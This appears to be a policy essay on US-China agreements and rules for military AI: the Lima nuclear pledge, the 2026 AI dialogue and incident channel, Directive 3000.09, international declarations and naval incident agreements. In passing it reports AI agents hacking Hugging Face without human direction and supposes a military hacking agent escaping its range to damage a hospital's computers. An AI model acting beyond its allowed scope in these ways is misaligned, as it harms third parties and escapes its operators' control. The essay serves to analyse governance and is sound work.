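American officials had wanted a Chinese commitment on nuclear weapons and AI for some time. In May 2024, a State Department official said the United States would welcome a promise from China and Russia that people, not AI, would make nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain and France had already made that promise.

The two governments had only a weak forum for discussing AI. Biden and Xi had agreed in California in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The presidents made the commitment at a summit in Lima on November 16, with no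 working group in place to follow it up. Officials have said little in public about how they settled the wording.

The presidents affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase too vague to rule anything out. Both governments' written accounts of the meeting include these points in nearly the same words.

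The commitment covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the information a president would use to make it. Either country could use AI to detect missile launches, track the other's submarines or draw up lists of nuclear targets. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If AI software made a similar mistake today and a leader had ten minutes to respond, a person would still make the decision, but it would be based on a false warning. The Pentagon believes that China is moving toward a posture of launching its missiles on warning of an attack, which would make such errors more dangerous.

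The commitment also has no verification mechanism, and it is hard to see how one could work. An inspector would need access to each side's nuclear command system, which is among the most closely guarded secrets either government has. Even then, engineers could change the software after the inspector left.

The lack of verification matters less for this commitment than for most, because neither president has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. For the same reason, each side probably promised only what it already intended to do. The commitment's main value may be as a precedent, because it was the first time the leaders of the two countries had jointly named a military decision that AI should not make.

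### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing on May 14 and 15, 2026. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the two sides discussed the idea but did not formalize it. Both accounts could be true if the leaders agreed in principle and left the details for later.

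The summit also set up a Board of Trade, but only for "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* said this seemed to leave AI, military technology and export controls "outside the room". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

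On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries now had an AI dialogue, and that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI as part of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under Trump, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had said it would be, but officials from the two countries had already met on AI in Geneva under Biden.

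Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. At first the visit seemed to have produced nothing formal on AI, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without an agreement. Hours later the White House published a fact sheet that included the dialogue and the incident channel, and China published its own list of outcomes the next day.

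### Two texts of one agreement

The White House published the American text as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text's sentences on AI. Xinhua published the Chinese text as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh of eight points.

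| Subject | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Topics | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

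The sentences match so closely that officials must have negotiated them. The most visible difference is the name of the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake, and he wants American documents to use "super intelligence" instead. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's text doesn't use the term, so Xi either didn't agree to it or agreed only that Americans could use it.

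The difference in names could matter in a dispute. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, and neither country has announced such a system. If an ordinary image-recognition program caused an accident, a lawyer who read the American text literally could argue that it was not an "SI incident". This reading is strained, since the White House clearly means AI in general, but neither text defines the term or explains what counts as an incident.

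The other differences are smaller. "Established" suggests that the dialogue already existed, which the September meeting supports. "Agree on the establishment" could mean that more work remained. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American deadline but not the Chinese one.

In a paragraph after the eight numbered points of China's text, the two armed forces agree to conclude a memorandum on "crisis communication and prevention" as soon as possible. The paragraph doesn't mention AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributed the planned memorandum to China's foreign ministry and described the Chinese statement as light on details. China's later account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention the memorandum, so only the promise to write one is public.

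### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

The leaders met for the third time that year on November 19, during a regional summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had set out Washington's aims. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He hoped the dialogue would prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

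On November 20, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military AI, and he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. He put it in three ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
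- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These would have very different effects. The table applies each to three situations.

| Situation | Any military decision | Major military actions | Launch of a major operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun automatically shoots down an incoming missile | Forbidden, unless switching the gun on counts as involvement | Probably allowed | Allowed |
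| An officer launches hundreds of drones, which then choose their own targets | Forbidden, unless the launch order counts | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Software starts a large air attack by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The broadest version, read strictly, would require both navies to change defenses they already use, while the narrowest would allow almost everything either military is known to be developing. The word "involved" also requires little, since an officer who watches a screen while software picks targets is involved in some sense. Bessent was giving a television interview and may not have meant to draw these distinctions, but nobody has published a text that would settle them.

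China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's proposal that the two countries work together against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions. Nor does it record that Trump agreed to the proposal, although it says both sides had agreed on an "action plan" for the wider relationship.

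Xi's phrase could also mean something different from Bessent's. Bessent was talking about who approves an attack, while Xi was talking about safety risks, which suggests that he was thinking at least partly of systems that escape their makers' control. A drone that does what its commander programmed it to do is under human control in that sense, even if it selects a target that nobody has approved.

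Neither government mentioned the military point in any written statement it released after the talks. Beijing may not have agreed to it, Xi may have agreed in conversation but not wanted it in print, or Chinese officials may have thought that "human control" covered it. The last explanation fits China's earlier position, since its defense ministry had demanded in March that people remain in control of all relevant weapons. But it does not explain why Washington also left the point out, when Bessent considered it so important.

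*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding is best described as an American official's account of a conversation. Even if the account is accurate, the understanding adds little to what the two militaries already claim to do. Admiral Cooper and Chinese state television had both previously said that people make the final decisions on strikes.

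The leaders also seemed to disagree about rules for AI more generally, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) indicates. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a more modest agreement but doesn't specify the guardrails.

### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

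By early December, there was no public sign, at least in English, that officials had held a separate AI dialogue in November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" would be the leaders' meeting. If so, the two sides kept their promise, because Trump and Xi did discuss AI. But a few minutes in a summit about trade, Taiwan and drugs would be little time to compare how they test models.

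Both governments have agreed to establish the channel, but neither has announced that it is open. According to EconoTimes, public statements did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Officials may have exchanged telephone numbers without publicizing it, since a working channel doesn't need an announcement, and its first use in a real incident may also stay secret.

### How earlier lines performed

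The United States and China have set up direct lines before, and several have failed when they were needed. In January 1998 their defense ministries agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea and in the air, and later that year they opened a telephone line between the presidents. Lim and Kok recalled that when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in May 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

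On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the island with 24 people aboard. About half a day passed before a senior Chinese diplomat met the American ambassador. China held the crew for 11 days. The 1998 agreement provided for meetings but not emergency calls, so it was of little help that day. Officers used it that September to hold a special meeting about the collision.

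The two defense ministries set up a telephone link in 2008. In 2015 the two militaries added a procedure for using it in a crisis, so the memorandum planned in 2026 would not be the first document on the subject. On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, although people often describe the call as unanswered. Its defense ministry said that the United States had used force and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

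That refusal was a political choice that better equipment wouldn't have changed. China also cancelled several kinds of military talks in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. China seems to cut off contact when it is angry, which is when the United States most wants it. Chinese officials have also worried that safety procedures make American patrols near China's coast less risky and therefore more frequent. And a Chinese officer who answers the phone may have no authority to say anything until the leadership has met.

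Contact has worked better when the people involved already knew each other. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, saw intelligence that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. He called his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming, and called again in January 2021 after the riot at the US Capitol. Both calls got through, though nobody can prove that they made a difference, because there was no attack to prevent.

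Relationships between senior security officials in the two countries don't last long. When military contacts resumed after the 2023 summit, General Charles Brown spoke by video with Liu Zhenli. In August 2024, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Zhang Youxia in Beijing. Trump dismissed Brown in February 2025, and China announced investigations of both Liu and Zhang in January 2026.

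Some AI incidents would allow more time to respond through a channel than a collision does. A reply within twelve hours would still be useful if malicious software built with AI were spreading over several days, but it would come too late if two automated systems were reacting to each other within minutes.

### The dispute over regular contact

Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the two governments could easily set up an alert system, but questioned whether they would use it effectively. He expected little change in the competition itself. He also noted that private companies were absent, which is a practical problem because they run the most powerful models.

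According to Lim and Kok, a swarm of 700 AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human direction in July 2026. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have suspected an American intelligence agency. OpenAI's engineers would have been best placed to explain the breach, and an American official could have sent a useful alert only after hearing from them.

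Mistrust adds to the difficulty. On September 8, less than two weeks before Bessent proposed the alert system, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models' capabilities and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said that Beijing saw America's "zero sum" attitude as the main obstacle, but he thought the two sides could cooperate on some shared interests.

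Supporters of the channel reply that it doesn't depend on trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued that the two countries only need to recognize that they share vulnerabilities. Named contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures would help them establish facts and intentions before either side misread an accident as an attack. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level and military contacts could make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

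The record of earlier hotlines partly supports both sides. The skeptics are right that a new hotline won't make an angry government answer. But regular meetings would let officials agree in advance on what an alert should contain and get to know the people who would receive it. The talks are worth more than the hotline, so the lack of any reported working session in November is a worse sign than the lack of a published telephone number.

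A confidential channel might also make warnings less likely to speed up the rival, as in Ding's model of competing companies. But this would require the two governments to trust each other enough to share bad news about their own systems through it.

### How far the channel covers military systems

Neither September text excludes military AI from the incident channel, and Bessent's original proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security. But the other evidence suggests that the channel's designers had civilian models in mind. The dialogue grew out of economic talks led by a Treasury secretary and a vice-premier for the economy. EconoTimes reports that Bessent described the alerts as warnings about serious incidents involving each side's models, and his other examples concerned testing before release. China listed military crisis communications separately.

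If two warships nearly collided, officers would presumably use the military link, whether or not software was steering. The two governments would use the AI channel to discuss a runaway commercial model. Cases between these two are harder. Suppose a PLA unit trains an AI agent to break into networks on a closed practice range, and the agent escapes and damages an American hospital's computers. The incident involves AI, but also a military program that China has strong reasons to hide.

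A warning would be especially valuable here because the Americans would otherwise see what looked like a deliberate PLA attack. It would also harm China by confirming that the PLA trains agents to attack. In an invented example, losing that secret would do China 5 units of harm and American retaliation would do it 100. The warning would then be worth sending if it lowered the probability of retaliation by more than 5 percentage points. It might lower the probability by 20 points if the Americans believed the explanation, but by only 2 if they could not check it and suspected a cover story, in which case China would do better to stay silent.

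The same calculation applies to an American agent that escapes into a Chinese network. For military systems, the channel's usefulness depends on verification measures that neither government has discussed in public. Until the two governments agree on such measures, or at least confirm that the channel covers military incidents, they are more likely to use it to share news about a company's model than about a weapon.

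## Published rules and international declarations on military AI

Trump and Xi published no text in Shenzhen about military decisions, but each government has issued statements about how armed forces should use AI. The most detailed is the Pentagon's rule for approving autonomous weapons, while China's are mostly appeals to other governments. A rival learns less from these statements than it would from the systems they cover. A Chinese officer who reads the American rule learns who must approve a new weapon, but not which weapons those people have approved.

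### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, seven months before it announced Replicator. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

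The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, although news reports often say it does. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they don't have to steer it or pick each target. American officials explained in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation.

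Before the Pentagon formally develops a drone that searches a valley for missile trucks and attacks any it finds, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. A slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops receive it. Testers must show that the drone works against an enemy trying to fool it. If it can't finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or seek an operator's input. A substantial change to its algorithms or intended targets requires new approvals. The deputy secretary can waive these approvals when there is an urgent military need.

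The directive has broad exceptions. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it doesn't bind the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations.

The best-known American rule on military AI also doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons. On an ordinary reading, that excludes software like Maven, the best-known American use of military AI, which proposed and ranked targets in Iran but fired nothing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing this gap by treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system.

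The 2023 revision made the procedure clearer but not much stricter. It lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it imposed no major new limits. A Department of Defense official called it "a clarification, not a major change".

The public can't see how the Pentagon applies the procedure. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The Pentagon must, however, notify congressional committees of changes to the directive and of any waiver, and report to Congress every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed any such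 weapons.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which says earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and accuses America's competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. The deadline fell in early September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new version.

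The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some American rules on AI will be secret even if the new directive is public. Nguyen and Horowitz noted in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he asked how the revised policy would guard against the risks of autonomous weapons and of AI targeting recommendations. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff assigned to prevent civilian harm.

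NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an unnamed Pentagon official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this. "In the loop" usually means that a person selects the target, and the directive sets out a procedure for approving weapons that don't need a person to do so. The official may have been describing current practice. Because the directive is public, anyone can spot the mismatch, which they could not do if a Chinese official gave a similar assurance about PLA rules.

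Congress may make parts of the directive harder to change. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill on June 10 that would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft is more specific about human judgment than the directive. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the system record the data and logic it used to select targets. It would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, but would not forbid using it to choose nuclear targets. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the committee was not trying to slow it down.

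Much of the checking would fall to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The administration's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### The Political Declaration

The United States turned its domestic principles into an international text in 2023. It presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague that February and issued a revised version in November. The declaration is not a treaty and does not provide for inspections.

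Governments that endorse the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy undertake to review the legality of their military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train the people who operate it, and test it for its defined uses throughout its life. They also promise to reduce unintended bias and to keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. The February 2023 text included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the November 2023 version dropped it. In Lima a year later, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

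Endorsing states agree to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. Each government decides what information is appropriate, just as it decides what counts as "appropriate" human judgment.

The Congressional Research Service counted 58 states endorsing the declaration in November 2024. In May 2026, CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* put the number at 54 besides the United States. Whether the United States is counted does not fully explain the difference, but both figures describe a broad group of mostly friendly governments, which China has not joined.

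### China's papers and its definition

China published its *Position Paper on Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* in December 2021, for a conference on the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The paper's main demand, according to Qi (2026) in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, is that all countries, especially major powers, develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly. Chinese diplomats have also repeatedly called for such systems to stay safe, reliable and under human control. China's defense ministry made a similar argument when it criticized American targeting in March 2026.

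Qi, who teaches at Peking University, describes China's approach as "somewhat more explicitly regulatory" than the American one. This is a fair description of Chinese diplomacy, in which Beijing calls for international rules under the United Nations. China's November 2025 arms-control white paper likewise presents AI, outer space and cyberspace as new areas for which all countries should work out rules together. But these documents mostly concern what states in general should do, and they don't specify who in the PLA must approve a new weapon.

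China has been more precise about which weapons it would prohibit. In a 2022 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, it divided them into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems and gave five characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

- it is lethal
- no person intervenes or has control at any point in its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills without regard to conditions or targets
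- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect

An acceptable system can be highly autonomous, as long as people can suspend it at any time and it complies with the laws of war. The table applies the American and Chinese definitions to hypothetical weapons, on the assumption that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics.

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | China's 2022 paper |
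|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a truck an operator chose | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Acceptable if the operator can call it off |
| A drone that hunts for missile trucks, with an abort button | Autonomous, senior review required | Acceptable |
| The same drone with no radio link | Autonomous, senior review required | Neither |
| A machine that kills at random, can't be stopped and rewrites its own behavior | Autonomous, with almost no chance of approval | Unacceptable |

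No competent military would want the last of these, since it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. China would therefore give up nothing by accepting a ban limited to such machines. The hard case is a drone without a radio link, which appeals to both militaries because it can keep operating when signals are jammed. China's two categories don't cover it.

The American directive covers far more weapons than China's proposed ban, but mostly requires only paperwork and testing. China would ban a very small category of weapons and has published no procedure for the rest. Under its own definition, each country can build almost anything it is likely to want.

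No PLA counterpart to Directive 3000.09 is publicly known. Outsiders don't know who approves a Chinese autonomous weapon, what tests it must pass, whether a commander can waive them, or whether an officer has to confirm each target. Hundreds of *PLA Daily* articles insist that the commander must have final authority, but they don't reveal whether any binding order requires it.

### Three summits

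The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits so governments could discuss military AI outside the slow UN talks. The summits produce non-binding statements.

| Summit | Outcome | Supporters | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | more than 50 | endorsed | endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | more than 60 | endorsed | did not endorse |
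| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at first, later 45 | did not endorse | did not endorse |

The totals for the first two summits come from RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. Press accounts disagree about China's record. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report in Dawn, suggests that China endorsed neither of the earlier texts, but the Dutch hosts listed China among the supporters in The Hague.

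The texts became more specific with each summit. In The Hague, governments mainly agreed that responsible use should be a priority. The Seoul text added principles on human control and accountability, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The REAIM (2026) text from A Coruña begins by stating that military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security" when used responsibly. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". China stopped supporting the texts when they moved from priorities to principles, though with only three summits this could be a coincidence.

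At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 governments present signed on the day. RSIS counted 40 later that month, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, including Britain, France, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine. In Reuters' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), several delegates said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. This helps explain the caution of smaller American allies, but it explains less about China, which had already declined the Seoul text when those relations were better.

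### Votes and talks at the United Nations

American policy moved in the same direction at the UN. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against it and China abstained. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another by 156 votes to 5. This time the United States voted against it, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, but China did not.

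A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have to come from the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which have been running since 2014. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a result. The United States opposes a ban, arguing that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

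In September 2025, 42 states, not including the United States or China, told the negotiators that their draft text was a sufficient basis to begin negotiations. The UN had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* attributed the lack of one largely to disagreement about what an autonomous weapon is.

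### Whether Beijing answered in kind

A Chinese directive would be the clearest sign that American openness about rules had drawn openness in return, but Beijing has still not published one, although the first American directive came out in 2012. China's major papers appeared when the UN calendar called for them or when it wanted to promote its wider ideas about governing AI. The 2021 paper was written for a treaty conference, nine years after the first American directive, and the white paper came almost three years after the revised one. Of the four responses to a disclosure, China's record looks most like "ignore", with some competition over who writes the international principles.

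The PLA could probably publish an approval procedure without helping an enemy much, since by Green and Long's reasoning the wartime value at risk is small. Its silence is still poor evidence of whether China has strong rules, weak rules or none. The PLA keeps most of its regulations from foreigners whatever they contain, and the party may not want a public text that its own officers or foreign critics could quote against it.

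The rules the United States publishes have had more influence on allies. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted the principle that its personnel would exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in using AI. NATO's principles of October 2021, quoted in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, contain the same words. Even close allies don't copy everything, though, and Britain preferred the phrase "meaningful human control".

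### A standard or a cheap promise

CNAS argued before the Beijing summit that an established policy lets American diplomats speak to China clearly and with authority, and encourage responsible behavior without constraining American capabilities. But if the policy doesn't constrain the United States, a Chinese official has little reason to treat it as evidence of restraint.

Readers can infer little from a published rule, as an invented example shows. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks the Pentagon is equally likely to review its weapons strictly or loosely. A strict Pentagon would publish a rule 95 percent of the time, and a loose one would do so 80 percent of the time because publishing makes it look good. When the analyst sees the rule, the probability of strict review rises only from 50 to 54 percent. Now suppose the Pentagon published the rule with supporting evidence, such as records of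 weapons it had refused. If a strict Pentagon would do this 95 percent of the time and a loose one only 20 percent, the probability would rise to 83 percent.

Inspecting the weapons wouldn't settle the question, because some drones can operate autonomously or not, depending on how their owner chooses to use them. Just Security cites the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A Chinese engineer who captured one of these drones could work out its capabilities, but not which of them American officers had orders to use.

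The promise has some drawbacks for Washington, though. Because the existing rule was public, Gallego could more easily question Hegseth about the rewrite, and the Senate committee could more easily copy the review process into its bill. China's leaders can also see from the June memorandum that the American rules are about to change, which may worry them if they suspect the new ones will be looser. Publication makes the Pentagon answerable mainly to Americans, but it also gives China some incidental benefit.

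That benefit would grow if the Pentagon published totals from the reports it must already send Congress, showing how many weapons it reviewed, how many it refused and how often it waived the review. Totals would fall short of the transparent reviews Human Rights Watch has asked for, and they would still be the Pentagon's own figures. But they wouldn't help an enemy defeat any particular weapon, and publishing false totals would be risky because members of Congress would have the full reports.

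## A proposed agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, and the problem of checking it

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", under which governments would agree on rules of the road for uncrewed ships and aircraft that meet foreign forces. The rules would cover outward behavior, so each side could watch whether the other kept them. American sailors can see where a Chinese drone ship goes, for example, even though they can't read the software that steers it. The hard part would come after a collision, if one side claimed that its machine had malfunctioned and the other had to decide whether to believe it.

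### The 2021 proposal

Horowitz and Scharre outlined an agreement but did not draft its text. States would share information about autonomous systems they planned to send into disputed areas, and their militaries would consult about incidents, perhaps over a hotline. Militaries could also mark their machines with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous each one is, and keep them out of certain places, such as a demilitarized zone or an airline route.

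Ideally, the rules would enforce themselves because breaking them would hurt whoever broke them. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, soon faces enemies who won't surrender. For autonomous systems, Horowitz and Scharre suggested that a country could announce its uncrewed ships will shoot back but never shoot first. If every country did this and meant it, no uncrewed ship would start a battle.

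Such an agreement works only while neither side gains much by shooting first. Before the First World War, centuries-old rules governed how warships could capture merchant ships. Submarines could obey these rules only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, so navies eventually let submarines sink merchant ships without warning. A navy that expected to lose most of its uncrewed boats to an enemy's first salvo would have a similar reason to reprogram them once war seemed close.

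The idea has had some support in China. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, called for US–Chinese confidence-building measures that would include military AI, citing a 1972 US–Soviet naval agreement as an example. But few people worked on the details. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether an autonomous-incidents agreement was feasible. After a workshop for the project, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before.

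### The naval agreements of 1972 and 2014

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into each other, and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. Under its terms, as listed by the Federation of American Scientists, each navy promised to avoid collisions, keep out of the other's formations, use accepted signals when maneuvering nearby, and not simulate attacks on the other's ships. Each would normally give three to five days' notice of any activity dangerous to ships or aircraft. Naval attachés would pass on information about incidents, and officers would meet every year to review how the agreement was working.

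The agreement didn't limit weapons, and it needed no inspectors because a captain can see whether another ship is cutting across his bow. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, but Soviet warships still deliberately pushed against American ones in the 1980s. American and Russian officers toasted the agreement's fortieth anniversary in 2012. With Russia at war in Ukraine, nobody expected a celebration of the fiftieth, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022).

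China long opposed a similar agreement because it implied that the two countries were adversaries like the United States and the Soviet Union, according to an account on a Department of Defense website. China dropped its opposition in 2014, when the two defense ministries signed two memoranda.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2014) covers encounters between warships and between military aircraft. It notes that the international collision regulations apply to naval as well as merchant ships. In September 2015, the two countries' defense ministries added rules for air-to-air encounters in a supplement to the memorandum (U.S. Department of Defense, 2015).

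The other memorandum is a closer model for sharing information about AI. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) allows each side to brief the other on new strategies and white papers, and to invite observers to exercises. Everything is voluntary, the host decides what observers see, and either side can leave with written notice. Colonels meet once a year to review what happened. Neither side may share the content of a notification with a third party without written permission. That rule makes it easier to admit something embarrassing, but it would stop the United States from publishing a Chinese explanation that turned out to be false.

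The results have been weaker than those of the 1972 agreement. The Japan Times' *Despite agreements, risks linger of U.S.-China naval mishaps* (2015) described the arrangements as mostly nonbinding, with exceptions that the two sides sometimes interpreted differently. American and Chinese warships nearly collided in 2018, and in 2023 the United States complained that a Chinese warship had passed a destroyer unsafely in the Taiwan Strait. The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) had predicted further incidents because the memorandum did not address the underlying dispute. The two countries disagree about what foreign militaries may do near China's coast, which rules about safe distances cannot settle.

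None of these agreements was written for autonomous systems. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a former US submarine officer, examined the gaps in the agreements. Some existing texts mention uncrewed aircraft, but the two countries would need new or amended rules for uncrewed surface ships. Underwater drones could be even harder to include. Even the 1972 agreement applies to submarines only when they are surfaced, according to Department of the Navy guidance.

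### Proposals from 2026

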